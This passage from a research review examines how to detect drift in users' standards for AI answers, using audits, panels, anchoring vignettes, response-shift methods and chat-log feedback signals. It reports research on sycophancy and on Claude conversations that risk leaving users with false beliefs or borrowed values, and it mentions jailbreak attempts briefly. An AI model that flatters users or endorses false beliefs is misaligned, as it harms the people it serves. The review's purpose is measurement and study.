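Even if none of this happens, an imprecise audit can produce a convincing false result. Suppose true quality rises by 0.30 over six months, satisfaction rises one for one with it, and no user's standard changes. The correct values are then β = 1 and γ = 0.

The auditors' grades are right on average, but individual grades are too high or too low by chance. Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences in quality. Suppose it is 0.6 among the answers one person receives within one wave.

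The regression estimates β, the increase in satisfaction per point of graded quality, by comparing answers with high and low grades. Some of the high grades are luck, so an answer graded one point above average is really only 0.6 points better, and users are only 0.6 points more satisfied with it. The estimate of β is therefore 0.6. Multiplying it by the 0.30 rise in average grade over time gives 0.18, the part of the rise in satisfaction that the regression attributes to quality. Satisfaction actually rose by 0.30, so the regression attributes the remaining 0.12 to the passage of time, and the researchers would report it as drift even though none occurred.

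The audit measured the average rise of 0.30 correctly, because chance errors cancel out over thousands of answers. The mistake comes from converting that rise into an expected change in users' ratings at a rate learned from single, noisy grades. Recruiting more people would not correct the mistake and would only make the researchers more certain of the wrong number.

The error can also have the opposite sign. If quality fell by 0.30 and satisfaction fell with it, the same regression would wrongly show that users had become harder to please by 0.12. If quality rose by the same amount while users became more demanding by 0.12, the false drift would cancel the real one, and the study would find no change in how hard users are to please.

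One remedy is to have several auditors grade every answer independently and use the average. The table shows what happens in the example.

| Independent audits per answer | Reliability of the average | Credited to quality | False drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A cheaper remedy is to repeat the audit for a random sample of answers, estimate the reliability of the grades and correct for it. If two equally noisy teams grade the same answers, the correlation between their grades estimates the reliability of a single grade, which here would be about 0.6. Dividing the estimated β of 0.6 by that reliability gives 1, so quality accounts for the full 0.30 and the drift disappears.

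The researchers have to calculate that correlation within each user's answers. Some users mostly ask for things that assistants do well, so both teams will give their answers higher grades, which raises the overall correlation. If the overall correlation were 0.7 and the researchers used it, 0.04 of false drift would remain.

The errors in the two audits must also be independent. Running the same LLM judge twice doesn't achieve this, because the judge will tend to repeat its errors. If the two runs correlate at 0.9 but the true reliability is 0.6, the corrected β would be only 0.67, and the study would still report a drift of 0.10.

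Even a sound correction leaves uncertainty. If the researchers knew only that reliability lay between 0.55 and 0.65, the corrected drift could be anywhere from −0.03 to +0.02, so they could not detect a real drift of that size.

### Panels of trust and expectations

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chat assistants, calls for a study that follows users for 6 to 12 months, partly to distinguish real satisfaction from the effect of unhappy users leaving. Existing panel studies are shorter and simpler. They mostly ask about trust or usefulness, and their results are mixed.

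Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed staff at North Carolina's transportation department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Among the 124 people in the analysis, perceived usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, while trust hardly changed, from 3.20 to 3.24. But participants rated how useful they expected Copilot to be in the first survey and how useful they had found it in the second, so the fall suggests that Copilot disappointed them rather than that their standards rose.

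Many people's answers changed in ways the averages didn't show. Of the 19 people who were most enthusiastic at the start, 68% ended in a less enthusiastic group, while 40% of the 35 sceptics became more positive. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. People land in an extreme group partly by chance, perhaps because they filled in the survey on an unusually good or bad day, and their next answers tend to be closer to the average even if their opinion hasn't changed. A panel can reduce the problem by taking several ratings from each person before sorting people into groups.

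*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students about their trust in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, before a lecture, after it and after a later project, using the same questionnaire each time. In the last two surveys, students also reported whether they felt their trust had changed. This is a useful check because someone whose score rises but who reports no change may just be using the scale differently.

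Trust can rise quickly within a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with an AI's help, and their trust rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, mainly among those who started with low trust. Regression to the mean could explain why this group's trust rose most, but not why the average across all participants rose. Perceived competence also rose in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

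Very few studies have compared changes in users' ratings with an objective measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's trust in an AI system fell as they worked through 15 examples, though the trend was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the experimental conditions. The researchers also tried to model trust over time against the system's actual trustworthiness, which is close to the ideal regression, but the model overfitted, fitting noise in the data, and they reported no result.

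Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, compared confidence with accuracy in three waves over six months at a German institute. On the hardest of four maths problems, belief in the solutions exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so one person's answer moves a percentage by three to five points. People also joined and left between waves, so any change over time may come from the change in participants.

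Even very short panels lose participants. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 28 physicians were supposed to rate a clinical AI assistant every day for five days. Their ratings showed no trend, but the test for a trend could include only the ten physicians who gave ratings on all five days.

For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) classified a much larger dataset of 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. They found trust and distrust nearly balanced, with shifts around major model releases. This balance reflects the attitudes of whoever was posting at the time, so individual users could have changed a great deal in both directions without moving it.

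Even a clear rise in trust would not mean that standards had fallen, because the student could trust the assistant more and also demand more of it.

### Half a million rated Claude conversations

The closest evidence from a product in everyday use comes from Sharma and colleagues. Besides the 1.5 million ordinary conversations described earlier, they studied 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. They used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights.

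They measured "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each of the three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation could count as moderate if the assistant endorsed a questionable belief, or if the user relied on the assistant to say whether they were a good person or regularly let it make significant decisions.

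This works as a rough audit of one aspect of quality, since the grade does not depend on the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the main results count only conversations graded moderate or severe, so a one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation is counted.

The share of these flagged conversations rose over the year, with the sharpest increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The share of rated conversations that got a thumbs-up also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, despite a dip to 72.8% in December. Users approved of flagged conversations more often than usual.

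Users getting more of the harmful conversations they like can't explain most of the 8-point rise in approval. Even if flagged conversations had grown from nothing to a tenth of the sample, and users had approved of every one, overall approval would have risen by only about 2.4 points. The rest must have come from other conversations, and better answers could account for it.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether people were simply bringing riskier topics. The six topics with the highest rates, which included mental health and personal relationships, became more common among the rated conversations. But the share of flagged conversations also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot be the whole explanation. The check does not rule out a shift within each topic, such as relationship conversations moving from choosing a gift to deciding whether to leave.

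They also found that mental health conversations were flagged more often in months when those conversations were more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only about 14 monthly figures, and any two quantities that both climb over a year will be strongly correlated. For software development, the correlation was −0.92.

The researchers offer several explanations for the rise and do not choose between them. Newer models may behave differently, since the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was spread over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing painful subjects or asking for advice. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating it. And as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had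 fewer to complain about, so the flagged conversations would have made up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

Anthropic also reports in its summary of the research that sycophancy, meaning flattering users and agreeing with them, has been declining across generations of its models. If so, increased flattery is less likely to explain the whole trend, and a change in the users or their requests becomes more plausible.

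In conversations where harm seemed to have occurred, users marked the assistant down only for harm they had noticed, which is the clearest sign that their approval diverged from their interests. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's words against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

None of this shows that any individual's standard fell, because Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who has always enjoyed hearing that they are right would have given a flattering answer a thumbs-up in both 2024 and 2025. To find drift, researchers would need to see the same person reject that kind of answer at first and accept it later.

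### Who chooses to rate

Users' willingness to rate a conversation can change even if their opinions don't, and most never explain why they did or didn't rate one. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and users are satisfied with 80% of them. At first, users rate 2% of the conversations they like and 4% of those they dislike, because annoyance prompts them to click. That produces 160 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 67%. A year later, dissatisfied users have decided that clicking changes nothing and rate only 2% of the conversations they dislike. That leaves 160 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so the approval rate is now 80%, although users are as satisfied as before.

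The bias could also hide a fall in satisfaction or make steady satisfaction appear to fall, depending on who loses interest in rating. Anthropic expects its sample to overrepresent the best and worst conversations, because people tend to rate the ones that stand out. This would barely distort a trend if the excess stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The population of users changes as well. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of generative AI across six markets rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Many of the people rating assistants in 2025 were therefore not regular users a year earlier, and their standards may differ from those of earlier users.

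Companies could reduce these problems by asking users to rate randomly chosen answers and recording who ignores the request. If they also asked the same people again later, they could start to build a panel.

### Knowingly accepting errors

A person can be satisfied with an assistant while knowing that it makes mistakes. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a CJR article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports on interviews that Northwestern University researchers held with 20 people who use AI to find news. All 20 preferred AI to going directly to a publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said they knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. They still turned to established news outlets for deeper research and important stories.

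A study by the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation, with 53 interviews, also found that people liked being able to tailor what they read. Both studies describe people who use chatbots to avoid the advertisements and paywalls on news sites. It may be reasonable for them to accept a less accurate answer if it is quicker.

Some participants in the Northwestern study knowingly accepted some error, but probably not as much as they were getting. They looked for the names of trusted outlets among the citations, often without opening the links, and reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. But the EBU audit found that sourcing was the most common problem in such answers, so these readers were relying on the feature most likely to be wrong.

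Larger surveys suggest that awareness of errors is common. Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). This figure reflects only errors that people noticed or suspected, and they had not necessarily accepted those answers. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) describes national evidence of "vigilant trust", meaning that people expect AI to be beneficial but remain aware of its risks.

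Trust among users can be a misleading guide to how use affects people. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Press Gazette reports from the same survey that about a fifth of people in general trust chatbots' answers. People who distrust chatbots are less likely to become users, so the gap doesn't mean that using chatbots doubles trust.

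All these surveys measure how much error people tolerate now, with no earlier measurement for comparison. People who accept mistakes today may have been just as tolerant of a hasty web search ten years ago. Asking them to recall their past tolerance would be unreliable, and even their accounts of what they do now can be wrong. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they verified everything an LLM told them, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. A panel that asked people how many errors they would tolerate would therefore also need to record which flawed answers they actually used.

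## Asking users to re-rate the same fixed answers

In a panel built on real conversations, the answers can change along with the people rating them, but reference answers stay the same. Survey researchers have long used fixed items to deal with the related problem that two people can mean different things by the same rating.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a method called anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people from short descriptions. In one survey, people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They then answered the same question about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, for instance, supports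 an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in the government cares and suffers in silence.

Every respondent reads the same vignette about Moses, so if two groups rate his say in government differently, they are probably using the scale differently. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. After King and colleagues adjusted for the vignette ratings, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

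The simplest version of the adjustment records only where a person's own rating falls among their vignette ratings. With three vignettes there are seven possible places: below the lowest, level with it, between the lowest and the middle, and so on up to above the highest. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1. If someone gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order, researchers may only be able to identify a range of possible places.

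The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if a respondent says Alison has "a lot of say" but would say the same of himself only if he had more influence than she does. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same thing. King and colleagues found this kind of failure while considering a health vignette about someone who can run 20 km. In pretests of some wordings, several people in sub-Saharan Africa took a wish to run such a distance as a sign of oddness or even mental illness, and so judged this person less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

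### An example with three reference answers

In a study of assistants, users rate reference answers instead of the vignettes, and they rate an answer from their own recent work instead of rating themselves. Suppose the graduate student uses a scale from 1 to 5 to rate three reference answers, each containing R code of a different quality, and one fresh answer from her own work.

| | Low reference | Middle reference | High reference | Fresh answer | Place of the fresh answer (1 to 7) |
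|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second wave | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Her rating of the fresh answer rose from 3 to 4, but the fresh answer ties with the middle reference both times. So how the student rates answers changed, and any change in the answers was too small to show on a five-point scale. Without the reference ratings, the rise would normally look like an improvement in the assistant.

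If she had given the second fresh answer a 5, the same as the high reference, the answers would have improved too. If she had given it a 3, the same as the low reference, they would have become worse, even though her rating of fresh answers would not have changed.

Simply subtracting the average change in the reference ratings from the change in the fresh rating would show a false improvement in the assistant. The references rose by an average of 0.67 and the fresh answer by 1, a difference of 0.33. That difference exists only because the high reference already had full marks and could not rise.

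Subtraction also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that people use scales in roughly equal steps. But when the two researchers reanalysed wellbeing research from leading economics journals, they could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results by assuming plausibly unequal steps, and about 60% by allowing steps of any size. Researchers who report average changes in ratings should therefore check whether their conclusions hold if the steps are somewhat unequal.

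### Scale shift or a changed standard

Researchers usually use vignettes to remove differences between raters and compare what is left. In a study of drift, they want to explain the change in the rater, and they have to separate scale shift from a changed standard.

King and colleagues write that the Chinese respondents had lower "standards", meaning that they needed less influence to choose a given category. That alone doesn't show that the respondents would put up with less influence. Similarly, the student may now give a 4 to code that used to get a 3 and still ask for the same changes.

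To find out, researchers can give the user a choice with consequences for each reference answer. The student could either use the code as it stands for a short task or spend five minutes getting it improved. Or they could give her some money and ask her the most she would pay for an expert-corrected version. They would then draw a price at random and, if it was within her limit, sell her the corrected version at that price. Since her limit doesn't affect the price, she has no reason to understate her limit.

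In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) combined ratings and choices in a similar way. They asked 300 people in the UK to rate the life satisfaction of five fictional characters and to choose between gambles that could leave someone in one character's situation or another's. They had some participants rate first and others gamble first, to check whether one task influenced the other. A drift study could randomize the order for the same reason. But the gambles were hypothetical, and people may be less demanding when getting a better answer takes real time or money.

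Asking users to re-rate the same answer holds the quality q fixed in the earlier acceptance model, Φ((q − s)/σ). If acceptance changes, this suggests that the standard s has changed, provided that users still perceive the answer the same way and the spread σ is the same.

In the earlier example, audited quality left 0.22 units of the change in the student's behaviour unexplained. If a whole group's standards fell by that much, acceptance of a reference answer exactly at their old standard would rise from 50% to about 59%. With 500 people judging it in both waves, the 95% margin of error would be at most about 6 percentage points, so researchers could expect to detect the change. For a reference answer two units above the old standard, acceptance would rise only from about 98% to 99%. The most useful references are therefore those that about half of users accept at the start.

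Taken together, the ratings and choices narrow down the explanation:

| Ratings of references | Choices about references | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Unchanged | Scale shift |
| Up | Accepts more | Lower standard, or flaws that the user no longer notices |
| Unchanged | Accepts more | Lower standard with stricter marking, or less time to spare |
| Down | Accepts less | Higher standard, or flaws that the user has learned to notice |

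Choices can also be misleading. The student might stop paying for improvements because she can now fix the code herself, or refuse to spend five minutes because her deadline is close. In each wave, the researchers could also offer her a similar choice about work that no AI produced, such as a colleague's rough notes. If she becomes less willing to spend time on those too, a shortage of time is a more likely explanation than the assistant.

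The researchers should also be careful about paying users for correct results. A large bonus would make users work to the researchers' standard, but the researchers want to measure the users' own standards.

### How well vignettes have worked

King and colleagues tested the method against an eye chart. People in China had considerably worse vision on the chart than people in Slovakia, but the two groups' descriptions of their own eyesight did not differ significantly. Adjusting those descriptions for the vignette ratings put the two groups in the same order as the chart did.

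Other tests were less encouraging. *Slipping anchor?* (2011) examined how older people in England reported their physical and cognitive functioning, and rejected both response consistency and vignette equivalence. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* compared ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and vignette equivalence also failed within some countries.

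A drift study compares people with their earlier selves, so it matters much more whether each user understands a reference answer the same way months later than whether two users understand it the same way. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing this consistency over time in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*. They asked 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes, then had 93 of them rate the same vignettes again three to six months later. They had chosen patients whose doctors expected their health to change, because such a change might also alter how the patients judged health.

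For 13 of the 16 vignettes, the average rating did not change significantly. Individual ratings changed a lot, but in both directions. The standard deviation of the changes was between 16 and 28 points on a 100-point scale, where one step on a five-point scale would be 25 points. Agreement between a patient's two ratings was mostly poor, ranging from 0.11 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Agreement was low partly because patients differed little from one another, but this less easily explains the size of the changes.

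The patients also thought aloud as they rated, but this didn't help the researchers decide whose way of judging had changed, because patients often mentioned one detail of a vignette the first time and another the second. Topp and colleagues concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for this purpose.

If ratings of the reference answers are equally unstable, one user's ratings are not enough to draw conclusions from. The student rated two reference answers one step higher each, which could easily be chance. Averaging over a group gives a more reliable estimate. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, the margin of error on the average change is about 4.5 points with 93 people and 1.9 with 500. Researchers could also ask some users to repeat the ratings after a week, when their standards have had little time to change. Larger changes than those seen after a week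 are more likely to be real, even when users move in opposite directions and the average stays the same.

In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues also tested response consistency. They had people describe and rate their own health, then showed them vignettes in a later interview that were really descriptions of themselves. For assistants, researchers could take an answer that the student had rated in her own work, change the variable names and the topic, and include it among the reference answers a few days later. If she is much more lenient when the code appears to belong to somebody else's project, her reference ratings are a poor guide to what she accepts in her own work.

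### Response shift and the then-test

Health researchers have studied changes in people's standards for decades, because patients often report a better quality of life than their symptoms would suggest. They call a change in the meaning of a person's self-assessment "response shift". It can come from a change in the person's internal standards (recalibration), in which aspects of life matter most to them (reprioritization), or in what they mean by "quality of life" (reconceptualization). Similarly, the student might begin to care more about speed than about clear comments, or to think of a good answer as a draft to repair instead of finished code.

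*Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that explored response shift through interviews and similar methods. In one study, 54% of patients who had received a stem cell transplant indicated that they had changed what counted as a good quality of life. Some called their quality of life good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. In another study, people starting dialysis came to see life on dialysis as worth living. When their health later declined so far that they could no longer live by their priorities, some decided to stop treatment.

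These cases show why researchers need to look at choices. The transplant patients may have changed their standards or only their use of the word "good". "Recalibration" can mean either, so a study that finds it may not have found a change in what people will accept. The dialysis patients' standards, however, determined whether they continued treatment.

One common way to measure recalibration is the then-test, in which people re-rate their past state from their present point of view. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates it with a patient called Bill, who rates his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. His score improved by 3 points, but under the then-test, 2 of those points count as recalibration (from 8 to 6) and only 1 as less pain (from 6 to 5). *Is there a response shift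 in generic health-related quality of life* used the same arithmetic with patients after surgery for glioma, a type of brain tumour. A nurse told them to judge their earlier health afresh rather than try to remember and copy their original answers.

However, patients have to remember how they felt, and their memories may be wrong. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier quality of life as worse than they had reported it at the time on seven of ten scales. Their average score for how well they could carry out their usual roles was 72 at the time and 41 in retrospect. The study attributes the gap to faulty memory, but a researcher using the then-test could have attributed it to recalibration. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried to adjust the then-test for poor recall among older hospital patients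 and concluded that recall was likely to distort such retrospective reports. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* draws on interviews about how patients answer then-test questions, and argues more broadly that the method replaces one set of biases with another.

Studies of assistants can avoid much of this problem because the student can reread the code she received in January, whereas Bill can't feel his old pain again. Suppose she rated that code 3 in January. If she rates both it and her new code 4 in June, the whole rise is recalibration. Her own saved answers also concern work she cares about, but she may recognize them, and she may know by June that the code contained a mistake.

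The shifts found in health research give a rough idea of how large a study of AI users would have to be. *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures* reports preliminary results from a review of studies published up to June 2019. Median effect sizes were small, below 0.40 for every method and area of health, but the effects varied too much for the reviewers to combine them in a simple way. Serious illness presumably changes people's outlook more than an AI assistant does, so researchers should plan to detect smaller effects than these.

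### Designing the reference set

King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, but found that the first two or three provided much of the benefit if they were close to respondents' self-ratings. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, recommends spacing the vignettes across the range of people's self-ratings, and asking for the self-rating first, then presenting the vignettes in random order. If the vignettes appear from worst to best, people may assign one to each point on the scale.

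Each set of reference answers should cover one kind of task and one kind of flaw. People don't agree on how to rank clumsy code that works against elegant code that gives the wrong result, and the student could change which she prefers without becoming more or less demanding. The questions also need answers that won't go out of date between waves.

#### Remembered answers

Users may remember a reference answer, or even the mark they gave it, and repeat the mark to be consistent, which would hide any drift in their standards. To reduce this problem, researchers can write two parallel sets, A and B, with matching questions and flaws. Half the users rate A first and B second, and the other half rate them in the opposite order.

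The sets need not be exactly equal. Suppose users would always rate set B 0.3 points higher than set A, and their ratings of the same material have risen by 0.2. Users who rate A first and B later will show a rise of 0.5, and those who rate B first and A later will show a fall of 0.1. The average of the two changes is 0.2, which is the correct figure.

#### Answers that look old

A reference answer from an early model may look dated a year later, even if its content is still correct. Users may then rate it lower without any change in their standard for content, because they have become used to a different layout or tone or because they assume that old models are unreliable.

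The researchers could remove dates and model names from the reference answers and write them all in a plain style. Better still, they could also keep a second version of each answer, with the same content rewritten in the current style at each wave, and randomly choose which version each user sees. If users reject the old version more often than before but still accept the restyled one, they have become more demanding about presentation. If they reject both more often, they have become more demanding about content or better at spotting flaws in it.

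#### New knowledge and hidden flaws

*Anchoring Vignettes* names educational testing as the one area of research where the method clearly fails. A test question cannot serve as a fixed anchor because people's responses depend on their knowledge as well as on how they use the scale. Health vignettes can have a similar problem. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns that people who have had a condition may rate a description of it differently.

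Reference answers with hidden flaws have the same weakness. For example, R code might silently delete every participant with a missing value. In January the student accepts the code because she doesn't notice the deletion. By June she has learned to check for this and rejects the code, but she would have rejected it in January too had she known.

Ratings of answers with obvious flaws, such as leaving out half of what the user asked for, depend less on the user's knowledge. But a set with only obvious flaws would miss the errors that users are most likely to accept by accident. Researchers can include both obvious and hidden flaws, and for the hidden ones, ask users whether they accept the answer both before and after explaining the flaw.

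The invented figures below assume that everyone who misses the flaw accepts the answer.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Users who notice the flaw unaided | 50% | 62% |
| Users who accept the answer before the explanation | 60% | 60% |
| Users who accept the answer after the explanation | 20% | 35% |

Before the explanation, acceptance is 60% in both months because users have become both better at noticing the flaw and more willing to accept it, and the two changes cancel out. The lower standard shows up in the figures after the explanation. Once users have heard about a flaw, they will look for it next time, so for the next wave the researchers need a parallel answer with a different hidden flaw of similar importance.

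#### A comparison group

Users' ratings might also change because they have practised rating or because of news stories about AI mistakes. A comparison group that rarely or never uses assistants can rate the same references on the same dates. If ratings of the references fall by 0.3 points in that group and by 0.1 among regular users, regular use may have made people 0.2 points more generous, even though both groups became harsher.

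The groups may differ in other ways, and people who have never used an assistant are scarce. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to use an assistant more or less. Goff (2022) explains in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* that random assignment balances people's rating habits between groups at the start, but the habits stay balanced only if the treatment does not change them. Months with an assistant could well change how freely people give high marks. The difference in ratings would then be a real effect of using the assistant, but researchers would still need participants' choices to tell whether their standards had changed.

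## Follow-up questions, repeated requests and corrections in chat logs

Companies already hold years of chat logs, which record how people react to answers they actually needed. The reaction is often in the user's next message, but people write that message to get something done, not to report an opinion, so researchers have to infer what it means.

### What a user can do next

Suppose the assistant has just written code for the graduate student to compare test scores in two groups. The invented messages below show what she might write next.

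| Signal | What the student might write | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "I meant the second survey." | The assistant misread her, or her request was vague |
| Rephrased request | "Test whether the two groups' average scores differ." | The answer missed the point, or she has worked out what she wants |
| Correction | "You dropped everyone with a missing score. Put them back." | She found an error, or she is mistaken |
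| Challenge to the reasoning | "Why use averages when three scores are so extreme?" | She doubts the method, or wants to understand it |
| Request for a source | "Which textbook recommends this?" | She distrusts the answer, or needs a citation |
| Thanks | "Perfect, thank you!" | She is satisfied, perhaps because she missed an error |
| Leaving | Nothing | She has what she needs, has given up or is checking the code elsewhere |

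Researchers define these signals differently. "Clarification" can also mean that the user asks the assistant to explain itself. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks), counts corrections, interruptions and changes of direction as pushback. It also counts questions that cast doubt on one of the agent's choices, so the student's question about extreme scores would count. It excludes messages that give the agent its next step or information it could not have had.

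Many follow-ups add a requirement. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched about 8,000 conversations for words that signal requirements such as a budget, a deadline or a comparison. About a fifth of follow-up messages introduced a kind of requirement the user had not mentioned before. As Tannenbaum points out, a transcript alone can't show whether the user had the requirement all along, learned of it from the answer, was correcting a mistake or had changed their mind.

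The number of follow-ups is therefore hard to interpret. The student may ask more questions because the code is poor or because it made her curious, and she may ask fewer because she is satisfied or because she is checking the code elsewhere.

She may also have given up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices who leave make no more corrections, so they could look easy to please in a simple count of complaints. The study also treated a user's pushback as one sign of trouble, which is reasonable for finding failed sessions but means the same label can't be used to calculate what share of failures users complain about.

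### Early attempts to read the signals

Developers of voice assistants faced this problem before chatbots became popular. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) listed signs that users of Amazon's Alexa were dissatisfied, such as talking over the assistant, abandoning a request, rephrasing it, or beginning with "no" or "I said". They used these reactions to improve how Alexa interpreted commands. If a request failed and a rephrased version succeeded, they treated the second interpretation as correct for both.

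They compared the system's interpretations of 2,000 requests before and after this training. The new interpretation was better in 367 cases and worse in 196, with no difference in most of the rest. The reactions contained useful information but also a lot of noise.

In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), Kim, Choi and colleagues studied Cue, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. They sorted users' follow-up queries by seven motives and eleven actions, then had GPT-4 apply the scheme. GPT-4's labels matched human labels 74% of the time for motives and 71% for actions.

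In 2,061 real exchanges, the first answer tended to have a lower satisfaction score when the user then clarified the request, removed or replaced one of its conditions, or criticized the answer. Kim and colleagues thought that users who asked for additional information were generally satisfied but needed more. A study that counted every follow-up as a complaint would mix these two groups.

However, the "satisfaction" scores came from eight trained evaluators who considered relevance and factual accuracy, among other things, so they are closer to an assessment of answer quality than to a measure of how users felt. Kim and colleagues also excluded exchanges in which the search engine had failed completely, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to the worst answers.

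*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error, in 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one of these signs, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. It was therefore less reliable at recognizing dissatisfaction, which matters more for detecting drift.

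### Why written feedback is noisy

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where visitors compare anonymous models. They sorted feedback into praise and four negative kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something the answer left out.

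Annotators read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Their agreement was 0.74 when they only had to choose between positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 when they also had to pick the kind of negative feedback. Positive feedback was rare. Feedback of any kind appeared in 43 of the 74 second user messages from LMSYS and 30 of the 34 from WildChat.

Shi and colleagues had found signals in only about one in eight WildChat conversations. Liu and colleagues' sample is tiny, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. Much of it probably comes from how broadly each team defines feedback. Liu and colleagues include requests such as asking for a label on one axis of a graph, which another researcher might treat as the next step in the work. If a company changed its rules for what counts as feedback between January and June, that could easily alter its results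 more than any real drift would.

They also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could do the labelling. In a test where every message contained feedback, the model recognized 69% of it. In complete conversations, it found only 36%, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer classifiers raise fewer false alarms but may still miss much of the feedback. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to detect pushback. Of the messages it flagged, people had independently labelled 88% as negative feedback, but on a separate public dataset it found only about 45% of disagreements.

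Feedback depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so even perfectly labeled feedback would not measure answer quality alone. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise or complaints were slightly worse than randomly chosen ones. Many of the praised answers came from jailbreak attempts, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules and encourage it when it complies. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise were the best on average, perhaps because users were pleased when a model handled a specific, difficult request. Prompts that led to complaints there were about as good as any others.

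This matters for drift because people can get better at asking. If the student's first prompts say exactly which scores to compare, she has less to clarify and will send fewer follow-ups, even if the model and her standard stay the same.

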